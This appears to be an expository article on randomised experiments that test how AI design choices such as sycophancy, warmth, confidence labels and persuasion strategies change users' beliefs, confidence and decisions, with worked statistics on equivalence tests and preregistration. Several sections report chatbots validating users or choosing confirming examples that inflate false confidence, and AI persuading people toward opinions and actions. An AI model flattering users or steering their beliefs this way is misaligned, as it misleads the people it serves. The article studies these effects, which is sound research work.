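# Experiments on how AI design choices affect human beliefs, reasoning and decisions

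## What these experiments measure and why they need random assignment

Experiments on AI design choices test whether a feature of an AI system changes what users believe, how sure they are, how they reason or what they decide. Researchers build two or more versions of the system, randomly assign people to them, and then compare the groups. The system is usually a chatbot that runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and generates replies to users. Even a small effect per person can matter because so many people use chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a figure of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by 2026.

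University groups run many of these studies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has co-run some of the largest. AI companies take part too. OpenAI gave researchers access to conversation data for a month-long study, and Meta staff tested confidence labels with the University of Copenhagen. The results inform decisions about which features to ship, whether to release a model and what regulators should ask for. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI changes people's performance at a task. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, reports that such studies increasingly inform release and governance decisions. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials, the general name for experiments of this kind.) It also reports that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 call for public reporting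 of safety evaluations, yet the usual evaluation methods largely compare AI systems with one another and leave out the people who use them.

### Design features at four levels

A design feature is a property of an AI system that its maker can choose, such as its tone or its memory of the user. An epistemic outcome is a measure of what a person believes, how sure they are, how they reason or how they use advice. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) count knowledge, understanding, truth and the avoidance of error among epistemic goals.

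Developers choose an AI's features at four levels, and the deepest is training. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to give the kind of reply they want. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would shift a user's political opinion most, and had the chatbot send that reply. With a small open model, this raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 to 9 percentage points.

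Standing instructions are easier to change. A system prompt is text that the developer gives the model before the user's first message, and it can turn one model into several quite different assistants. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used system prompts to make five versions of the same OpenAI model, including one instructed to validate the user enthusiastically. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. A sycophantic AI will probably answer yes both to a user who asks whether films are getting longer and to one who asks whether they are getting shorter.

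The interface is everything on the screen around the model's words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The screenshot included a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or none of these. The indicators made little difference to how accurate participants thought the answer was, with average ratings from about 3.7 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The effects on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

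The last type of design choice is presentation, meaning what people hear about the product before or while they use it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before they talked with an AI that was trying to change their views, and others read no warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is about risk messages for AI health information.

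Designers can often pursue the same aim at any level. Suppose an assistant that answers factual questions prints "not sure" under its low-confidence answers. The label is part of the interface, but the maker could also train the model to express doubt, instruct it to do so in the system prompt, or warn people when they sign up. These approaches might not have the same effect.

### Why tests of the model, or surveys of its users, fall short

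These experiments need to include people, even though testing a model by itself would be far cheaper, because a model that answers well alone may not help its users do the same. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and then to 1,298 people in the UK. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who could use whatever they would normally use at home.

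The transcripts show that many users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated ones, which did better and varied less. The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may well be smaller with current ones, but testing a model alone could not show whether it is.

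Researchers who only read an AI's output can get even the direction of its effect wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, asked which way they were leaning, and let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together. Judging from the transcripts alone, one would expect them to move further apart, as did 82.3% of the 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment.

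Comparing people who use an AI with people who do not is also unreliable, because the two groups differ in other ways that affect the outcome. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random regardless of their answer. Those who chose the human already expected much more emotional support from a human than from an AI, a gap of 2.24 points on the rating scale. Among those who chose the AI, the gap was 0.10 points.

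These prior differences showed up in the results. People who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation well above people who talked to a human. People who wanted a human and got an AI mostly did not, though they were somewhat more satisfied. Yet a language model that scored the transcripts rated the AI's replies about equally empathic in both groups. A survey of only willing users would have found an advantage for the AI without showing that it depended on who was talking to it.

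Choosing to decline AI can reveal as much about people as choosing to use it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who turned down AI advice gained more confidence in their own work than people randomly assigned to work without it. The two groups were in separate studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What random assignment does

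Suppose four people each answer ten factual questions with the help of the invented assistant. Each person has two potential outcomes: the score they would get with the "not sure" labels, written Y(1), and the score they would get without them, written Y(0). The difference is the effect of the labels on that person. Nobody can observe this effect, because each person takes the test either with the labels or without them. For illustration, the table shows both scores for each person.

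| Person | Y(0), without labels | Y(1), with labels | Effect | Would switch labels on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 0 | yes |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | +2 | yes |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | +1 | no |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | +1 | no |

The treatment is the version being tested, here the one with labels, and the control is the version without them. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, which here is (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 point.

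If people choose for themselves, Ana and Ben switch the labels on and average 8, while Chloe and Dev leave them off and average 4. The gap is 4 points, four times the true effect. Only 1 point comes from the labels, which is their average effect on Ana and Ben. The other 3 points come from the fact that Ana and Ben would have averaged 7 without labels, compared with 4 for Chloe and Dev. Statisticians call this 3-point difference selection bias. Researchers can try to correct for it by comparing users and non-users of the same age, education and so on, but only for characteristics they have measured.

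Assigning the labels by lot removes this bias. There are six ways to give the labels to two of the four people, and the resulting gaps between the groups are 4, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. Their average is exactly 1, the true effect. Random assignment makes the estimate right only on average over the possible draws. Any single draw can be badly off, like the one with a gap of −2, where the labels appear to do harm, so real experiments need far more than four people.

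A confidence interval shows how far the estimated effect might plausibly be from the true one because of the random draw. Suppose a larger trial has 200 people in each group, and the group with labels averages 6.5 correct answers while the group without averages 6.0. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, is 2 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is √(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.1 to 0.9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true average effect. This interval excludes zero, but it is compatible with effects ranging from almost nothing to nearly one extra correct answer.

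A difference of half a correct answer out of ten is hard to compare with a shift of three points on an opinion scale. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation to get a standardised effect size, here 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Conlon and Schwardmann needed a common unit because their 30 tasks ranged from stock-market forecasts to gifts of money, and they report that the chatbot brought opposite-leaning people 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The same half a correct answer would give an effect size of 0.5 in a group with half the standard deviation, so a larger standardised effect does not necessarily mean a larger effect on anyone.

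The effect of being assigned a feature can also differ from the effect of using it. Suppose the labels appear only when a person taps a button, and half of the people who have the button tap it. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of offering the labels. If an untapped button changes nobody's score, and nobody in the control group sees labels, the whole difference must come from the half who tapped, and the average effect on them is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 correct answer. Comparing the tappers directly with the control group would be a mistake, because tapping is a choice, like Ana's and Ben's. A company deciding whether to add the button needs the effect of the offer, while a psychologist studying what reading the label does needs the effect of use. Paskov and colleagues define human uplift as the effect of "access to or use of" an AI, so a reader has to check which effect a given study estimated.

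### Four outcomes that need separate measures

Suppose Dev thinks there is a 70% chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant answers "Canberra" with its "not sure" label, and Dev's estimate drops to 55%. Dev's belief has changed and become more accurate, since the capital is Canberra. Dev is also less confident, but still writes "Sydney" on the answer sheet. Belief change, accuracy, confidence and the final answer are four different measures, and published studies often report only one or two of them.

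Changes in opinion are the easiest outcome to record. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with an AI model. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence shifted agreement by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that moved opinions more also tended to make the AI's claims less accurate. The experiments did not measure whether participants' own beliefs became less accurate, and many political opinions have no known correct answer to score against.

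Accuracy can be measured only on questions that have a correct answer. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) notes that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. It proposes testing whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about it. Conlon and Schwardmann were able to do this for the tasks in their set that had a correct answer, and found that accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

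AI help can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. Only 5.9% of those with the unmodified chatbot found the rule, against 29.5% of those who saw sequences picked at random, and the unmodified chatbot inflated confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and then after seeing its explanation. The prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% with little change in confidence, and the explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy further. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so some of that rise in confidence might come from seeing the question a third time. Steven Shaw and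 Gideon Nave found, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, that people with AI help accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time yet reported confidence 11.7% higher than people without it.

Action is the outcome most people ultimately care about, and attitudes turn out to be a poor guide to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Across the fifteen versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation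 between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05. With only fifteen versions, a rough calculation gives a plausible range of −0.5 to 0.55, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate correlation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI's advantage over human persuaders extended from attitudes to real donations when it competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. This is compatible with the petition study's result, because that study compares versions of an AI with each other rather than with people. An AI may beat a canvasser on both measures even if attitude scores don't help in choosing between two system prompts.

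## Writing a hypothesis that an experiment could refute

The worry that agreeable AI distorts beliefs is reasonable, but no experiment could refute it as stated. If people became more confident, became less confident or changed their minds after talking to an agreeable chatbot, any of these results would fit. To turn the worry into a hypothesis, a researcher has to settle eight things before collecting data. The table shows these choices for agreeable AI and for the invented assistant that prints "not sure" under its low-confidence answers.

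| To settle in advance | Agreeable AI | "Not sure" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design feature | The chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory | The assistant labels the answers it is unsure of |
| Mechanism | Users take the picked examples for a fair sample | Users check or reconsider labelled answers |
| Outcome and measure | Share of users who find a hidden rule; change in confidence from 0 to 100 | Shares of the AI's wrong and correct answers that users submit as their own |
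| Population | Adults on an online research panel | Adults who use a chatbot at least weekly |
| Comparison | The same chatbot with examples picked at random | The same answers without labels |
| Direction | Fewer users find the rule, and confidence rises | Acceptance of wrong answers falls; acceptance of correct ones barely moves |
| Smallest effect of interest | 10 percentage points fewer find the rule | A fall of 10 points for wrong answers, or of more than 3 for correct ones |
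| Result that would count against it | Discovery falls by clearly less than 10 points | Acceptance falls by clearly less than 10 points for wrong answers, or clearly more than 3 for correct ones |

The hypothesis is that the label lowers acceptance of wrong answers by at least 10 percentage points and lowers acceptance of correct answers by no more than 3. It needs both parts because a label that made people doubt every answer would satisfy the first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports this kind of problem in an experiment with 400 people. Disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words reduced reliance on bad advice but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, although a plain disclaimer did help on law-school admission questions.

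Other experiments with real systems have had mixed results. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. People whose AI hedged with "I'm not sure, but…" agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those whose AI did not hedge. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, put an uncertainty score beside each medical answer. With the score, people agreed with 55.1% of wrong answers and 76.6% of correct ones, compared with 51.7% and 82.7% without it. Both differences are in the wrong direction for the label hypothesis, though a score on every answer is a different feature from a label on a few.

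The figures of 10 and 3 should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A 10-point fall in acceptance of the wrong answers prevents 2 errors, while a 3-point fall in acceptance of the 80 correct answers means users reject 2.4 more of them. The label is then worth having only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which seems right for medical questions and doubtful for trivia questions. If the assistant were wrong more than 23% of the time, the label would be worth having even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

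These thresholds are easier to meet when the label picks out errors more accurately. Suppose the label appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and doesn't change how people treat unlabelled answers. For acceptance of all wrong answers to fall by 10 points, acceptance of the labelled ones must fall by 10 / 0.6, or about 17 points. Acceptance of labelled correct answers can fall by up to 3 / 0.1 = 30 points before acceptance of all correct answers falls by more than 3.

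Naming the population matters because one feature can have opposite effects on different people. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people an AI adviser for personal finance decisions that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves financial experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make others less willing. The AI withheld advice at random, so better advice cannot explain this. If a feature raised acceptance by 8 points in half of its users and lowered it by 8 points in the other half, a test on all users together would find no average effect.

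A researcher should test the mechanism separately by asking a few people how they interpret the "not sure" label, which can work as the table describes only if they read it as a reason to check the answer. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked.

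### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The second half of the label hypothesis is that something hardly changes, and an ordinary significance test cannot support that. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A larger p-value may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study was too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one social psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

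The uncertainty scores show why this is a mistake. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 48 people in each group each saw four correct answers, giving 192 responses per group. If those responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.1-point fall in agreement with correct answers would be roughly −2 to 14 points. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss more than four times the 3 points the label hypothesis allows. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

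In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a lower and an upper bound, between which any effect is too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect at or below the lower bound, and another whether they rule out an effect at or above the upper bound. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the effect as practically zero. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between the bounds. (The figure is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.)

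A non-inferiority test uses only one bound. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment has an advantage over the standard one, such as a lower price, and they want to know that it is not much worse (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*). The test suits the correct-answer half of the label hypothesis because it would not be a problem if the label made people accept more correct answers. The researcher only has to rule out a drop of more than 3 points.

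The next table gives verdicts for four invented results. The figures are falls in acceptance in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Verdict on the label hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (11 to 19) | 0 (−2 to 2) | Supported |
| 5 (1 to 9) | 0 (−2 to 2) | Refuted: the fall is real but too small |
| 15 (11 to 19) | 7 (4 to 10) | Refuted: users reject too many correct answers |
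| 8 (−2 to 18) | 2 (−4 to 8) | Undecided |

In the second row, the effect on wrong answers is statistically significant but still counts against the hypothesis. In the last row, neither effect is significant, so the study is inconclusive. The standard for support is hard to meet because if the true fall were exactly 10 points, the interval would nearly always include 10, however many people took part. A common compromise is to require only a fall greater than zero and use the 10 points to choose the sample size.

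Axelsson stresses that a badly run study can make a claim of little or no difference look true. If participants never notice the label, the two groups will behave alike and the correct-answer half will pass. The wrong-answer half gives some protection because it would fail in the same study. Small losses can also add up when each new version only has to match the last. An assistant that lost just under 3 points with every update could be almost 15 points worse after five.

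### Fixing the plan in advance

These thresholds are worth little if the researcher can choose them after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against this by having the researcher file a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. For the label experiment, the record would include the two outcomes, the thresholds, the rules for excluding participants and the results that would lead to each verdict.

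Without such a record, researchers can easily pass off chance findings as predictions. A researcher who tests a label that has no effect on ten independent outcomes has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one significant result. Reporting only that result, with a theory devised to fit it, is an example of HARKing, or "hypothesizing after results are known". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that readers then place too much confidence in the finding, which is less likely to replicate than one predicted in advance.

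A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed in advance. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns that the researcher hadn't committed to predicting, which makes it a good source of hypotheses. Kim and colleagues preregistered their study, but they used an exploratory analysis to trace the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers. The first half of the label hypothesis turns that finding into a prediction that new data could refute.

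Researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that only two had no deviations. Nine of the studies disclosed none of their deviations. The critique *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that a plan does not control the rate of false positives if researchers feel free to adjust it. Most researchers seem more tolerant of deviations. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) cites a survey in which 83% accepted disclosed deviations, though views differed sharply on how large a deviation could be.

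It is also unclear how much preregistration changes published results. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related non-preregistered ones. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found neither. Researchers chose for themselves whether to preregister, so the comparison does not rule out an effect.

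*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends preregistering trials of AI and openly reporting any deviations from the plan. It also recommends setting thresholds for practical significance in advance and requiring p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims.

### A hypothesis derived from a model

A formal model can supply several parts of a hypothesis, including the mechanism, the direction of the effect and the conditions under which the effect should disappear. Batista and Griffiths began with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h). The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of seeing d if h were true. The reasoner sees some initial evidence, picks a hypothesis h\* and tells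 a chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot draws its next example from the world, regardless of h\*. A sycophantic chatbot draws an example as if h\* were true, and the reasoner, unaware of this, treats that example as independent evidence.

Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and is considering two rules, "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers". The second is true, but the user gives the first a probability of 70%. Every example of the first rule rises by two, and we assume that one in ten examples of the second does. The user names the first rule, and the sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12. The user's probability for the wrong rule rises to 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. A second such example raises it to 99.6%. Nine times out of ten, an unbiased chatbot would have offered something like 20-4-10, which rules out the wrong rule.

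Across many users, the sycophantic chatbot leaves the average belief in the wrong rule at 70%, exactly where it began. In the model, people name each hypothesis with the probability they assign to it, so 70% name the wrong rule and end up 96% confident in it. The other 30% name the true rule. One in ten of them happens to see an example that rises by two and also becomes 96% confident in the wrong rule, while the rest drop that rule altogether. The average is therefore 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.70. With the unbiased chatbot, it would have been 0.1 × 0.96, or about 10%.

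The general result is E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀), where d₀ is the initial evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. It holds because the examples, across all users, follow the distribution that the users' existing beliefs imply. If everyone instead named the rule they thought more likely, they would all move to 96%, and the average would get worse. The argument doesn't require users to be vain or biased, but they must not know how the chatbot picks its examples.

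Batista and Griffiths tested this model with their number-sequence experiment on 557 people. They adapted it from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, and the hidden rule in their version was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, so the chatbot had only two chances to show them something new. It behaved differently in each of five randomly assigned groups:

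- Rule Confirming: it offered sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2".
- Rule Disconfirming: it offered sequences that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14.
- Random Sequence: it took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers.
- Default GPT: it ran the task without instructions on how to choose sequences.
- Agreeable: it praised the participant's thinking, also without instructions on sequences.

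The preregistered hypotheses were about discovery of the rule (H1), the change in confidence from the first round to the third (H2) and the default chatbot's effect on confidence (H3).

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1a: discovery differs across groups | 5.9% to 29.5%, p < .001 | Supported |
| H1b: lower with Confirming than Disconfirming | 8.4% vs 14.1%, p = .143 | Not supported |
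| H1c: Confirming similar to or lower than Default | 8.4% vs 5.9%, p = .686 | Depends on "similar" |
| H1d: lower with Default than Disconfirming | 5.9% vs 14.1%, one-sided p = .043 | Weakly supported |
| H2a: confidence change differs across groups | −56.8 to +9.5 points, p < .001 | Supported |
| H2b: greater rise with Confirming than Disconfirming | +9.5 vs −20.6, p < .001 | Supported |
| H2c: Confirming similar to or greater than Default | +9.5 vs +5.4, p = .159 | Depends on "similar" |
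| H2d: greater rise with Default than Disconfirming | +5.4 vs −20.6, p < .001 | Supported |
| H2e: H2b holds among people who missed the rule | +10.5 vs −15.8, p < .001 | Supported, with a caveat |
| H3: Default raises confidence | +5.4, p = .009 | Supported |

The confidence results are strong, apart from H2e. The chatbot's behaviour affected who missed the rule, so random assignment does not ensure that the groups in that comparison were alike. The discovery results are more mixed. H1b failed, and H1d passed only because the preregistered test was one-sided. The two-sided 95% interval for the difference, −16.6 to +0.1 points, includes zero. Neither H1d nor H3 would meet the 0.005 threshold.

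The failure of H1b is weaker evidence against the model than it might seem, because the model compares a sycophantic chatbot with one that draws examples from the world, which the Random Sequence group matches. The discovery rate was 29.5% in that group and 5.9% in the default chatbot group (a difference with an interval from 13.2 to 34.0 points), and confidence fell by 56.8 points instead of rising. This comparison is the most direct test of the theory, but Batista and Griffiths did not include it among their preregistered pairwise comparisons, so it is exploratory. The effect is too large to attribute to chance, but a replication should test it as the main hypothesis.

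The prediction of "similar or lower" in H1c and H2c is hard to refute unless the researcher has said what counts as similar. Batista and Griffiths ran exploratory equivalence tests with bounds of half a standard deviation, or ±11.9 points for discovery. A chatbot could double the default's 5.9% discovery rate and still fall within those bounds. The 8.2-point gap in H1d, which they treat as a real difference, also falls within them.

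The researchers disclosed three departures from their plan. They recovered partial data from unfinished conversations instead of excluding those participants. They replaced chi-square tests with permutation tests, which compare the result with those from randomly reshuffled groups. They also used a cheaper AI model than the one they had registered to judge whether each final guess was correct. Any of these choices could change whether a result with a p-value of .043 counts as significant, but they matter little for the largest effects.

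Dropout also differed between groups. In the Random Sequence group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in Rule Confirming, perhaps because repeated surprises are discouraging. If the people who left were doing badly, the Random Sequence group's discovery rate is inflated. But even if that 16.1% also gave no final guess and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's.

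### Rival hypotheses that predict different results

A successful prediction favours one explanation only if the others predict something different. Confidence might rise because the AI shows one-sided evidence, as in the model, or because its praise makes people feel clever. An experiment could vary the evidence and the praise separately and measure how each affects confidence. PsyPost describes an experiment on political chatbots by Rathje and colleagues in which one-sided facts drove the effects on certainty and extremity, while validation drove enjoyment. This points to the first explanation.

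An experiment could distinguish between three other accounts by telling users how the AI picks its examples. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the effect depends on users not knowing this. A simulation by Chandra and colleagues, which PPC Land reported in 2026, suggests that agreeable chatbots can lead even perfectly rational users into confident false beliefs, and that warnings do not fully prevent it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their sycophantic chatbot brought choices closer together, while most surveyed experts expected the opposite. They propose that users already allow for the sycophancy they are used to.

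| Account | Confidence without the explanation | Confidence with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users take the examples for a fair sample | Rises | Stays level |
| Warned users still get drawn in | Rises | Still rises |
| Users already discount the usual sycophancy | Changes little, unless the AI is unusually sycophantic | Changes little |

The 5.4-point rise with the default chatbot is already some evidence against the third account, although people may not expect sycophancy in a number puzzle. To tell the first two accounts apart, the researcher needs an equivalence test with bounds set in advance, perhaps ±3 points, because "stays level" is a claim of no effect. The researcher also needs to check that participants understood the explanation, since people who skipped it would gain confidence just as the second account predicts.

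## Changing one feature of the AI while holding the rest constant

To find out whether users become overconfident because of praise or because of one-sided evidence, a researcher needs a chatbot that praises more but picks its evidence as before. Such a chatbot is hard to build because an instruction aimed at one feature of a language model's replies usually changes others too. A chatbot told to "be warm" may also write shorter, vaguer or less accurate replies. The treatment is then bundled, meaning it changes several features at once, and any of them could have caused the effect.

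Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training models to be warmer also changed the length and accuracy of their replies. They took real conversations with chatbots, converted each reply into a warmer version meant to keep the same content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and were wrong more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four sets of factual questions.

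Suppose a researcher gave some people the original model and others the warm one, and everyone adopted the AI's answer 80% of the time. People with the warm model would score about 6 points lower (0.8 × 7.43) because its answers are less accurate, even if its tone had no effect on them. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that warmth makes people careless.

The invented assistant has the same problem if its maker tells it to express doubt in words instead of printing a label. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had models explain their answers while saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. One question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 answered correctly that the two then have the same velocity. When the prompt called for doubt, it added that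 they "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. People who trusted that answer less could have been responding to the doubt or to the bad physics. A current model would probably give better reasons for doubt, but adding them would still change more than the expressed confidence.

Shortening an instruction to the AI does not ensure that it changes only one feature. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses experiments that swap one word in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the output to gender. The experimenter controls the exact edit to the text but not how it changes the way the model interprets the prompt, so the experiment has no single well-defined treatment.

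Whether it matters that several features change together depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release the warm model needs to know the effect of the whole model, including its errors. A researcher who wants to claim that warmth itself changes beliefs has to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the errors. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) defines an AI's policy as the full set of rules by which it replies. Randomly assigning policies measures the effect of one policy compared with another, but it does not in general measure the effect of a feature, such as civility, that the policies were meant to change.

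### Every participant has a different conversation

In a live conversation, the participant helps create the treatment. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot instructed to be uncivil discussing politics separately with a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll opens with an insult and the conversation escalates. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect of getting the uncivil chatbot, but not of the effect of having an uncivil conversation, because the personalities that made one conversation nastier than the other may also affect what participants think of democratic institutions, the outcome in this example.

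Measuring the conversations afterwards and comparing people whose conversations were alike can make a feature appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose one version of an assistant expresses doubt in words, the plain version doesn't, and the doubt has no effect on anyone's score. Half of each version's users are careful and would average 8 out of 10 with either version, and the other half are casual and would average 4. With the plain version, only careful users ask follow-up questions. With the doubting version, everyone does. Among users who ask follow-up questions, the average score is therefore 8 with the plain version and 6 with the doubting version, so the doubt appears to lower scores.

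| Average score | Doubting version | Plain version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 6 | 6 |
| Users who asked a follow-up question | 6 | 8 |
| Users who asked none | (nobody) | 4 |

The first row correctly shows no effect. The second row compares users who behaved alike, and the doubt seems to lower their scores by 2 points. This happens because only careful users of the plain version ask a follow-up question, while users of the doubting version are equally likely to ask one whether or not they are careful. Researchers make the same mistake if they drop participants whose conversations did not go as planned or who failed to notice the doubt.

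Moving the random assignment inside the conversation is safer. At the assistant's third reply, for example, the software could randomly decide whether to include a sentence of doubt. Nothing the user has said so far can influence that choice, so the comparison is fair. This measures the effect of one expression of doubt at that point, which may differ from the effect of an assistant that expresses doubt throughout.

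Fresh and Shin also suggest limiting the AI to a fixed set of replies, so that the same exchanges recur across many people. This makes the conversation less free, and the same reply can still mean different things depending on what came before it. For example, "I understand your concern" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one.

### Seven ways to make the change

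Researchers can change a feature in at least seven ways.

| Method | What it holds constant | What it lets vary | Cost in realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-written answers | Every word that people in one group see | Anything else that differs between the versions | High: nobody can reply |
| System prompt | The underlying model | Length, content, hedging and accuracy; users can talk the AI out of its role | Low: products use them |
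| Fine-tuning (further training) | The starting model and the prompt | Anything the training examples teach | Low: developers shape personas this way |
| Selecting among candidate replies | The model and its instructions | Whatever tends to accompany the feature | Low, though replies take longer |
| Steering vector | The model, the prompt and the strength of the push | Traits that rise and fall with the feature | Moderate: needs a model whose internals are open |
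| Interface change | The AI's words, until the user replies | The user's next message, and so later answers | Low |
| Description of the AI | The AI itself | Facts that the description conveys; how people use the AI | Moderate: real publicity is messier |

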